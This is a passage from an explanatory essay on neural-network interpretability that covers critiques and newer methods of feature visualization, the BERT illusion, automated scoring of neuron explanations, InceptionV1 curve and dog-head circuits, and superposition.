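S is the average correlation between photographs of the same category, D the average between photographs of different categories, and V the average between photographs of a category and its visualization. For example, if S is 0.6, D is 0.4 and V is 0.45, the score is 0.25. A score of 1 means that the visualization of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, while a score of 0 means that it resembles them only as much as photographs of other categories do.

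The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1 and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion seems a little too strong. They accept that a good visualization might differ from photographs in the early layers because of unusual colours and textures, but object that the difference continues into layers that respond to parts of objects. Even so, the check covered only the output categories, while Borowski's participants did much better than chance using visualizations of neurons inside the network, so the images must show something real about those neurons. The check does establish that an image can excite the right output without exciting the intermediate neurons that a photograph would, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the image to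 trace how the network reaches an answer.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that whoever controls a model can make its visualizations show almost anything while hardly affecting its behaviour on ordinary photographs, so an outside auditor should not rely on the visualizations.

### What a maximum leaves open

There is also a mathematical limit on what an image that maximizes or minimizes an activation can reveal. Imagine three neurons that respond to the amount of fur in an image, x, on a scale from 0 to 1:

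| Amount of fur, x | Neuron A: x | Neuron B: x¹⁰ | Neuron C: 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three neurons activate most at x = 1 and least at x = 0, so perfect feature visualization would produce identical pictures for them. But an image with a moderate amount of fur barely activates neuron B and almost fully activates neuron C. Someone who has only the pictures and the highest and lowest activations can do no better than guess an activation of 0.5, and may be wrong by nearly 0.5.

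Geirhos and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any rule that predicts a function's values from its two extremes, there is a function with those extremes for which the rule is wrong at some input by at least half the distance between the lowest and highest values. Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than that, so in the worst case the images don't improve predictions. The result holds for neural networks in general, even if one knows that the function never decreases as its inputs increase, or that it is piecewise linear, as functions built from ReLU are. Guaranteeing better predictions requires knowing much more about the function, for example that it is a straight line with a single input.

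The theorem rules out a guarantee that the pictures are reliable, but it doesn't show that they are usually misleading, because training may produce neurons that are much more predictable than the worst case. The argument applies equally to the nine photographs that excite a neuron most, since they too come from the top of its range. In both cases, the practical remedy is to look also at inputs that excite the neuron moderately or weakly.

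### Exploration and confirmation

Olah's group could reply that it never asked anyone to trust the images on their own. The group warned in its 2017 article that feature visualization by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it routinely compared the images with dataset examples. In the circuits work it also examined the network's weights, and its case for curve detectors combined several kinds of evidence. Geirhos and colleagues still consider the images useful as a source of hypotheses, but want researchers to confirm those hypotheses by other methods. If researchers do so, a misleading image wastes some time but need not lead to a false conclusion.

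The mixed condition in the covering test weakens this reply. People who saw photographs and visualizations together did no better than people who saw only photographs, and the two lead researchers did slightly worse. So there is little sign that visualizations help someone who already has good dataset examples. However, nobody in these experiments saw the weights, which show what a neuron takes from the previous layer whether or not anyone can interpret its visualization. The defence of the early research therefore depends largely on how much the weights could confirm.

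### Better images since 2023

Some of the trouble may lie in the 2017 recipe rather than the idea behind it. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that on newer networks the recipe produces images with far more fine detail than photographs contain. Their method, MACO, keeps the recipe's Fourier representation but fixes each wave's strength at its average across ImageNet photographs. It adjusts only the phase, which determines where the peaks and troughs fall and which people rely on much more than strength to recognize objects.

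Fel and colleagues tested the images on 174 people, using a version of the covering test and three networks. Images from the 2017 recipe did not help significantly more than no images. MACO images roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer compared with no images, and a variant without transparency did slightly better. This is the best evidence so far that feature visualization can help people understand causes. But the test included only output categories, such as broccoli and cowboy boots, where recognizing the object in the picture may be enough to answer correctly. The study also had no group that saw photographs instead.

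Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, collect photographs that excite a neuron and adjust a generated image until its activations across several layers have the same distribution as those of the photographs, rather than maximizing the neuron's activation. They also give more weight to activations that contribute to the target neuron, so that grass behind a bird has less influence on a picture of its beak. The resulting images are much easier to recognize. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, matched 67% of their images of one network's categories to the right category, compared with 69% for real photographs, 13% for MACO and 7% for the 2017 recipe. Participants in a 58-person study also preferred the new images and described them more accurately.

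The method behind these clearer images had an advantage in the test on neurons inside the network, because participants rated how well an image matched photographs that excite the neuron, and the method had used such photographs as its target. It would probably also do well on the layer-by-layer check, but passing would mean less than it would for an older method, because this one optimizes for similar activations. Using photographs as the target also brings back some of the problem of the dog and the tennis ball.

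The most realistic images come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes such a model produce images that excite a neuron. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object that many features have no good description in words. They steer the diffusion model directly, so that it generates an image x with a probability proportional to

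p(x) × exp(β × s(x))

where p(x) is how likely the image is as a natural picture, s(x) is the feature's activation and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0, the images would be ordinary pictures unrelated to the feature. As β rises, the more exciting ones become more common. This replaces the search for a single best image with a sample of plausible ones, which should be more representative of what excites the feature.

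Zhou and colleagues applied this to 100 features from DINOv3, a recent image model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The new method's images averaged 2.92, and MACO's averaged 1.92. Images with a clear meaning can still misrepresent the feature, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that favouring natural pictures may hide unnatural patterns that the model relies on. Unconstrained optimization was good at finding such patterns. The pictures have improved a lot since 2017, but none of these studies shows that they help people predict a neuron's behaviour better than real photographs do.

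### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that studying a language model by reading the sentences that most activate each neuron can be badly misleading, even though real examples are hard to beat.

In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have found a clear and consistent explanation of the neuron, but it would have been wrong.

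Other neurons behaved the same way. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. Across four collections of text, however, each neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns. Random directions in the layer produced patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%. In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that mixing the neurons at random made most of the recognizable concepts disappear.

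Much of the explanation is geometric. BERT gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings, so these sentences form clusters, and each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space. Along any direction, the furthest sentences from one collection tend to be near one another, so they have something in common even if the direction itself has no consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend checking every explanation on several datasets.

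The same caution applies to the photographs in Borowski's experiments. Both the examples and the test photographs came from ImageNet, so people may have learned only what excites a neuron within ImageNet and might do worse on satellite images or cartoons. A generated image is at least not limited to what one collection contains.

### Scoring explanations automatically

Testing explanations on people is slow. Borowski's group later extended its work to nine image models, but a large language model can have millions of features to explain. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to both write and test the explanations, as *Circuit Insights* (2025) recounts. GPT-4 read the passages that most strongly activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what they had in common. Given only the description and some text, it then predicted the neuron's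 activation on every token. This is close to Borowski's test, with GPT-4 as the participant and a written description in place of the images.

The score is the correlation between the true activations a and the guesses g:

r = Σ(a − ā)(g − ḡ) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(g − ḡ)²)

The sums run over all the tokens, and ā and ḡ are the averages. Suppose the true activations on four tokens are 0, 8, 0 and 0. Guesses of 0, 1, 0 and 0 get a perfect score of 1, because they match the pattern and scale doesn't affect the score. Guesses of 0, 5, 5 and 0 get 0.58.

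Guessing a number for every token is expensive, so later systems mostly use easier tasks to test descriptions of features from sparse autoencoders. In detection scoring, a model predicts whether a feature is active anywhere in a passage. In a variant called fuzzing, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether they fit the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) estimates that using detection scoring and open models cuts the cost by a factor of about 150.

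The test depends heavily on which passages it includes where the feature is inactive. If a feature responds only to cats, the description "animals" fits every passage that activates it, and the mistake shows up only in passages about other animals, such as dogs. *DECODE* (2026) points out that activating examples do not test whether a description is specific to the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more careful design, in which one model writes the descriptions and another tests them on different articles. The examples come from the whole range of activations, which partly addresses the problem with using only the strongest ones, and some of the negative examples are passages where a similar feature is active but the tested feature is not. *SAGE* (2025) goes further by having GPT-5 agents design tests for their own explanations, then measuring how well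 the resulting explanations predict activations on new text.

However, the scores can be misleading. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The software usually cut each positive example so that the most strongly activating token was in the centre. Answering "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without using the explanation, gave an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the software's code, but a rule that only counted them did almost as well, at 0.969.

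OpenAI's original test had a similar flaw. Its data for each neuron began with the passages that activated it most. A rule that predicted activity in the first five got a correlation of 0.227 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4 got 0.160 using the explanations.

Chen did not find that the language models were exploiting these shortcuts. In the few cases where the position of the mark pointed to the wrong answer, the models rarely chose that answer. Still, a score like 0.838 is less impressive when compared with what is possible without any explanation, just as 68% on the covering test is less impressive given that people get 60% without help.

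Chen therefore cut new passages at random positions and repeated the guessing task on 49 features with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev's guesses had a correlation of 0.331 with the features' activations when it was given the right explanations, and only 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled between features. The explanations therefore carry information, although a correlation of 0.33 corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activations. Even a high score would show only that an explanation predicts when a feature is active. Chen cites work by Huang and colleagues in which explanations scored well but missed what the unit did in the model. An explanation that mentions the tennis ball instead of the dog could score well for the same reason.

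## Curve detectors: reading an algorithm from a network's weights

Generated images, photographs and written descriptions show what makes a neuron respond. The network's weights show how the neuron's response is computed, so they offer a separate check on an explanation of what the neuron detects. If a neuron detects dogs' heads, it should have strong positive weights from neurons that detect snouts and eyes, at the positions where a snout and eyes would be.

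The Clarity team built a research programme on this idea. *Zoom In* claimed that weights connect a network's features into circuits, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, and the weights between them. Olah and his co-authors called the claim speculative but thought it worth stating strongly even if it turned out to be false. They compared it and two companion claims to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

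A weight between two neurons means little to someone who doesn't know what either neuron represents. Olah says in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that this is why researchers often looked at the weights in a network's first layer, where the inputs are red, green and blue, but almost never at weights anywhere else. He therefore proposed two hard steps in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, the slides for a 2020 talk: correctly understand all the neurons, then understand the weights that connect them.

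This gives feature visualization a smaller role than it had in 2017. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) compares the generated images to variable names in a computer program and the weights to its instructions. Someone who doubts that an image describes a neuron correctly can check how the network computes that neuron from earlier ones, continuing back to the pixels if necessary. This takes only a few steps near the input but an enormous amount of work in the deeper layers.

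### What the curve neurons respond to

The team's main test case was a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer in its numbering of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The network learned to detect curves without being trained to, because curves helped it tell the ImageNet categories apart.

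Curves were a deliberately modest choice because they are only slightly more complex than edges, which most researchers agreed that networks detect. Many doubted that networks detect anything as meaningful as an ear or a car, and some thought they relied mostly on texture. Olah recalled a longtime colleague telling him that all interpretability research was "bullshit". Curves are also easy to draw for experiments, and curve detectors are close enough to the input for people to trace every connection back to it.

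*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them concern the neurons' behaviour:

- Feature visualization for these neurons reliably produces curves. It does so even with the diversity term, which rewards images for being different.
- The photographs that excite a neuron strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or slightly rotated curves.
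- The neurons respond to artificial curves at the expected angles, and don't respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
- As a photograph that excites one neuron rotates, that neuron's activation falls and the next one's rises, until the family has covered the full circle.

These arguments are more convincing together than separately. For example, many of the photographs that most excite neuron 379 show clocks, so photographs alone can't establish whether it detects clocks or curves. But plain drawings of curves, with no clock in them, also excite the neuron, and the best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images.

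The team studied neuron 379, which it calls 3b:379, most closely. To find out what the neuron responds to below its strongest activations, Nick Cammarata sampled images from across its full activation range and labelled over 800 of them by hand, without seeing their activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred direction. The labels matched the activations well. Strong activations came from curves, and the most negative values, before ReLU set them to zero, came from curves facing the wrong way.

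But strong activations are very rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. The team therefore measured how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation, which is found by multiplying each activation value by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 in 10% of cases, 20 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the rare strong activations provide two thirds of it. For neuron 379, curves and imperfect curves provided 55% of the average.

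The remaining 45% came from images in which Cammarata saw no suitable curve. The team attributed this to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that activated the neuron by chance. He could easily have missed some curves, since he had looked at so many that he was seeing afterimages. The researchers also traced activations back to the neurons in the previous layer that caused them and visualized the results, which showed subtle curves in many of the images without a labelled curve. They concluded that the neuron was better than a person at finding curves in these cases.

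This is suggestive, but the neuron gets its strongest input from earlier line and curve detectors. If those detectors were responding to noise, the picture would probably still show a faint curve. So 55% may well be too low, and it is hard to know by how much.

The team found other weaknesses in the curve neurons. When it varied the angle and radius of drawn curves in small steps, changes a person could barely see sometimes altered their activation by several standard deviations. Neurons in the network's second layer are similarly fragile, so the curve neurons may inherit the problem. Curve neurons also respond to a corner when one of its sides lies along their preferred curve.

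Curve detectors also respond more when there are short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel. The researchers called this combing and found it in curve detectors from many networks, but could not explain it. It might help the network recognize wheels, clocks or fur, or it might be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

*Zoom In* allows for some of this. It claims that curves make the neurons respond and that any other causes are rare or have a weaker effect. The evidence supports this fairly well, although support for the second claim depends on how one interprets the missing 45%.

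### How the weights detect a curve

The network builds its curve detectors in stages. Most neurons in the first layer respond to colour contrasts or to edges that are dark on a particular side. Some in the second layer combine pairs of edge detectors with light and dark swapped, so they respond to an edge whichever side is dark. The third layer has detectors for longer lines and tiny curves. The fourth, mixed3a, has larger curve detectors, but these also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, an effect called an echo. The curve neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, don't have echoes.

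Each of these neurons has 25 weights from every neuron in mixed3a, one for each position in a five-by-five grid. If the mixed3a neuron detects curves in the same orientation, the large positive weights form a curve across the grid. In effect, the later neuron responds to small pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. If the mixed3a neuron detects curves in the opposite orientation, the weights along the same path are negative.

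A simplified neuron that detects arches might have these weights from small arch detectors:

```
0   0   0   0   0
0   1   1   1   0
1   0   0   0   1
0   0   0   0   0
0   0   0   0   0
```

Its weights from detectors of upside-down arches are the same, except with −1 in place of 1. Let the bias be −2, and suppose that an early detector outputs 1 for its own kind of curve, 0.2 for the opposite kind (the echo) and 0.5 for a straight line. The neuron then treats five images as follows:

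| Image | Input from arch detectors | Input from upside-down arch detectors | Total with the bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An arch through all five points | 5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same arch with two points hidden | 3 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A straight line through the top three points | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2 | 0 |
| An upside-down arch touching the top three points | 0.6 | −3 | −4.4 | 0 |
| Five small arches along the bottom row | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

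The straight line excites both kinds of early detector equally, so their effects cancel. With the upside-down arch, the negative input easily outweighs the echo, which is presumably how the real network removes echoes. The small arches in the last row are the right parts, but they are misplaced and have no effect.

The real weights are messier than this, but also more structured. When an earlier detector is slightly rotated relative to the later neuron, its weights are often larger on the side of the curve where it fits better. From one curve neuron to the next, the whole pattern of weights rotates along with the preferred orientation. The team called this equivariance. Because of it, someone who understands one curve neuron understands most of what there is to know about the others.

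This reading of the weights is the fifth argument in *Zoom In*. The sixth is that later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve neurons in the arrangement one would expect.

In principle, the weights could also show that only a curve can excite these neurons, which no collection of images can do. The researchers did not get that far. Each curve neuron has 6,400 incoming weights from the 256 neurons in mixed3a, and *Zoom In* acknowledges many smaller weights whose role nobody understood. The researchers saw no sign that these let anything else excite the neurons, but a thousand small weights can outweigh a few large ones if their inputs are active together.

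The grids also simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 compresses the output of mixed3a into a smaller set of values, applies ReLU, and then applies five-by-five filters. The team multiplied the two sets of weights to get a single grid for each pair of neurons, which ignores the ReLU between them.

A sceptic could add that everyone expects a vision system to detect curves, and people tend to find patterns they expect. The team's best answer is high-low frequency detectors, a family of neurons that initially puzzled the team and that Olah said he had never heard anyone predict. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, which is a useful sign of an object's edge because the background of a photograph is often out of focus. Their weights are simple too. Each neuron takes input from neurons for fine patterns on one side of its grid and from neurons for smooth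 patterns on the other, and these weights also rotate from one member of the family to the next.

### Rebuilding the circuit by hand

The seventh argument is that the team rewrote the algorithm from scratch, as someone who understands it should be able to do. Olah wrote a small Python program that set a network's weights from the team's account of the circuit, without any training, and Cammarata extended it. The program covered hundreds of neurons across five layers, ending with curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested the handwritten neurons on drawn curves and found that they approximated the originals across a range of radii and orientations.

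The handwritten network addresses a serious worry about reading weights, that a person can give a plausible explanation of weights that actually do something else. If the explanation of the curve detectors had been essentially wrong, the handwritten network would not have detected curves. But its success shows only that the algorithm is enough to detect curves. The trained neurons may do other things as well, and comparing them with the handwritten ones on drawn curves is unlikely to reveal this, since the two sets could still respond quite differently to fur or leaves.

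Putting the handwritten neurons into the trained network is a harder test, because the later layers then depend on the replacements' output. Olah said in his 2021 interview that this was possible. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, Neel Nanda writes that the team inserted its neurons and "(mostly)" recovered the original performance, but he gives no figure. He also invites readers to find out how well they can write curve detectors by hand, for example by including colour, and how much of the performance they can recover.

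Nanda adds another open problem, testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research. A researcher swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference, then checks whether the network still behaves the same way. Nanda expected this to be difficult for images, because precisely controlled photographs are much harder to create than controlled sentences. Despite these gaps, he counts the image research as one of the main things that convinced him that reverse engineering a neural network was possible.

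### Dog heads facing left and right

The curve circuit detects simple shapes with an algorithm that a programmer might have chosen. The team also described a circuit for a more abstract task, recognizing a dog's head whichever way it faces. ImageNet has separate classes for around a hundred dog breeds, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs.

The circuit spans four layers. Over three of them, the network keeps separate sets of neurons for left-facing and right-facing heads, and at each stage the two sets inhibit each other. It then combines them in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. *Zoom In* calls this pattern "unioning over cases".

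A toy version shows what the inhibition adds. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. One neuron computes L = ReLU(l − r), another computes R = ReLU(r − l), and a final neuron adds L and R:

| l | r | L | R | Final neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit only partly follows an XOR rule, under which the final neuron responds to evidence for one direction or the other but not both at once. A dog's head can't face both ways, so strong evidence for both directions suggests a jumble of parts rather than a head.

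The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had found this solution. The weights depend on position, whereas people who think that networks rely on texture would expect the network to respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A neuron for a right-facing head and neck takes positive input from a head detector only on the side where the head should be. When the network combines the two directions, the areas it uses for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts end up in the same place.

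Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when it is changed. Olah reports one such test, in which the team removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This confirms that the network relies on the neuron for the direction it appears to detect, although Olah's slides give no error rates. The result is weaker evidence that the two pathways inhibit each other. To test that, one could remove only the negative weights between them and see whether the final neurons began to respond to jumbled heads.

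The circuit is also only part of how the network detects heads. *Zoom In* mentions that eyes, fur and other parts influence the later head detectors by more direct routes that bypass the left and right pathways. The handwritten reimplementation covered only curves, so nobody had shown that the described algorithm was enough to recognize a dog.

### How much of the network this explained

Before any of this work was published, Wei Dai, commenting on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, questioned whether a readable version of a network could be faithful to it. Dai pointed out that networks work with continuous quantities, while code such as the Linux kernel is discrete, so an exact match seemed impossible. Dai was also unsure how a looser match could work, and asked whether it would make sense to try the idea first on a toy network of 100 neurons.

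Gabriel Goh answered that his standard of unchanged accuracy allowed researchers to round the weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy. But he said the team was not interested in "interpretable approximations of the original network". He also saw no problem with continuous quantities, since people understand many numerical algorithms.

The curve circuit falls short of this, because the handwritten neurons are unusually good approximations of the originals but recover only most of the performance. Accuracy is also a lenient measure for such a small part of a network. The ten curve neurons are about 0.1% of InceptionV1's neurons, and the network might classify most photographs correctly without them. If so, even poor replacements would seem to do well. A fair test would compare the handwritten neurons both with the originals and with no curve neurons at all.

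Goh's standard was meant for a whole network, and the team was far from meeting it. Olah said in his interview that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the roughly 7 million in InceptionV1. The researchers had planned to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months, and their one paper became three. They came to think a complete investigation would fill a book.

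The team argued that this overstated the effort needed to understand a neuron. It had worked out the basics of the curve family at first glance and spent most of the time on rigour and detail. By 2020, according to Olah, it understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. However, even in those layers, many neurons had received only a few minutes of attention, a much lower standard than the one applied to the ten curve detectors. Such quick judgements rest largely on generated images and dataset examples, and the BERT illusion later showed how convincing a wrong first impression can be.

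Olah wrote in his slides, "Presently, no human being understands any non-trivial neural network." He challenged the field to fully understand one, with InceptionV1 as the obvious candidate, and asked how anyone would define success. He thought that demonstrating such understanding, however much effort it took, would profoundly change how people talked about neural networks.

In his review of *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Daniel Filan did not expect the approach to scale, because it involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand. In the interview, Olah agreed that this was a reasonable concern and the main drawback of circuits. He hoped that recurring patterns such as equivariance would reduce the work, in some cases by a factor of ten. People might also accept a huge amount of manual work if the stakes were high enough, or find larger structures that they could study without going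 through every neuron.

### Finding circuits automatically

Later researchers have automated part of the work by pruning, which removes the connections in a network that a particular task doesn't need. Andrade (2025) extracted a separate circuit for each of a vision network's output categories. Each circuit had to stay above a chosen level of "circuit substitution accuracy", a measure of how well it can replace the original output. On average, the circuits scored 90.9% as high as the unpruned network, with a sparsity of 45.3% (sparsity normally means the share of connections removed).

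*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* used the same measure and found much smaller circuits. A typical category needed 5% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Pruning often improved the score at first, and the score typically peaked at 188% of the original with 13.3% of the connections left. The researchers suggest that the full network has to use inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways.

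If they are right, these circuits leave out something important. A circuit that does much better than the original is not a faithful replacement for it, and a method that keeps whatever helps one category may discard the connections that help distinguish categories from each other. Inhibition was much of the explanation in the Clarity team's circuits, where it separated arches from upside-down arches and left-facing heads from right-facing ones.

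Pruning also identifies connections without explaining what they compute. In a network the size of InceptionV1, 5% of the weights would be about 350,000, seven times as many as in the largest circuit that Olah said anyone had carefully understood. The circuits for different categories can overlap heavily. Pairs in the study shared from less than 1% to more than 99% of their circuitry.

Reading such a circuit still requires knowing what its neurons represent, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls these neurons a roadblock for the original project. It revisits the network's early layers, using sparse autoencoders to look for features, including curve detectors, that no single neuron represents.

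## Neurons with several meanings: from a cat-and-car neuron to sparse autoencoders

Neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. It is the same neuron that visualizations with a diversity term showed in 2017 to respond to cats, foxes and cars. Examples like this led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to suggest in *Feature Visualization* that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

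According to *Zoom In*, the cat-and-car neuron responds to several different things, and the essay calls such neurons polysemantic. The images generated for it contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, but no subtle shared feature, such as a pair of bright round spots, that would account for all of them. For the dog-fur neuron, by contrast, more images led to a simpler explanation.

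Neurons with several meanings are a serious problem for anyone who reads weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links. Some may be useful to the network and others accidental, and the weight doesn't show which. A chain of four such neurons, the length of the dog-head circuit, has 625 combinations of meanings. An auditor would have similar trouble with a neuron that responds to both something dangerous and something harmless.

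InceptionV1's treatment of cars gave the Clarity team a clue to why these neurons exist. One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, with weights that make it respond to wheels at the bottom of the area it covers and car windows at the top. The network then spreads this car feature over several neurons in the next layer that mostly detect dogs, although one would expect that layer to contain a better car detector.

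The network formed a clean car neuron before mixing it with other things, so the mixing doesn't look like a simple failure to separate cars from dogs. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can distinguish them from the pattern across several neurons.

### Fitting three features into two neurons

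The suggestion depends on how many feature directions can fit in a layer. Two directions are orthogonal, or at right angles, if their cosine similarity is 0. When two features have orthogonal directions, the strength of one doesn't affect a reading of the other. A layer with n neurons can have at most n mutually orthogonal directions, but if small cosine similarities are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with n.

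Even two neurons can hold three features. Suppose that their activations can be negative, and that the network represents each feature like this:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Banana | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and neither neuron has a single meaning. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by that feature's numbers, adds the results and applies ReLU:

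| In the picture | Activations | Car reading | Dog reading | Banana reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car and dog | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A car on its own gives −0.5 for both the dog and the banana, which ReLU turns into 0, so the reading is correct. When a car and a dog appear together, each cancels half of the other's signal, which researchers call interference. When all three appear together, they cancel completely.

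Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. The alternative is to give the car and the dog a neuron each and ignore bananas. To compare the two, take the squared difference between the true amount of each feature (1 or 0) and its reading, add up the three, and average over pictures in which each feature appears independently:

| Chance that each feature is present | Average error, three overlapping features | Average error, two features and no banana |
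|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.00015 | 0.01 |

Overlapping the features is far better than dropping one if they are rare, because almost every picture that contains one of them contains only one. Dropping one is better if they are common, because they often appear together and interfere with each other.

Features interfere with each other much less in larger layers. In a layer with 528 neurons, such as mixed4d, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04, so one active feature hardly affects the reading of another. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their effects partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.19, compared with 1 for a feature that is present. With 200 active, the total is about 0.6, and readings become unreliable. So even a large layer can use superposition only if few of its features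 are active at once.

### Superposition in toy models

In 2020, the evidence for superposition was one circuit and a geometric argument. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that ordinary training can produce it. Most of them worked at Anthropic, and Olah was one of them. Their model takes a list of feature amounts, x, squeezes it into a shorter list, h, and tries to recover the original. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a later study of the same model, writes the two steps as

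h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the table of weights W is one feature's direction. Multiplying by Wᵀ is the reading step from the example above, and b is a bias for each feature. Training adjusts W and b to bring y as close as possible to x. The product WᵀW, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix, shows how much each feature leaks into the reading of every other. For the car, the dog and the banana it is:

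```
  1    −0.5   −0.5
−0.5     1    −0.5
−0.5   −0.5     1
```

Elhage and colleagues gave such a model five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the model stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so an active feature also raises the readings of its neighbours. ReLU can remove this interference only if a negative bias first brings those readings down to zero or below.

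Some of these small networks could also compute with features in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which each feature has its own neuron. If so, the clean circuits the Clarity team had looked for might exist, but only in the imagined larger network. They said it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks.

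Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Researchers at Anthropic first hoped to avoid such neurons by training language models without superposition, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and its text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts the next word perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words. Its average loss, the penalty that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. The researchers had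 trained models with only one neuron active at a time and still got neurons that they couldn't interpret.

### Older work on sparse coding

The remaining option was to train a network as usual and recover its features afterwards. Recovering the amounts of three features from two activations is normally impossible, because many combinations give the same result. It becomes possible if most of the amounts are zero, and the branch of mathematics that covers this case is called compressed sensing. Finding the features' directions as well as their amounts is called dictionary learning or sparse coding.

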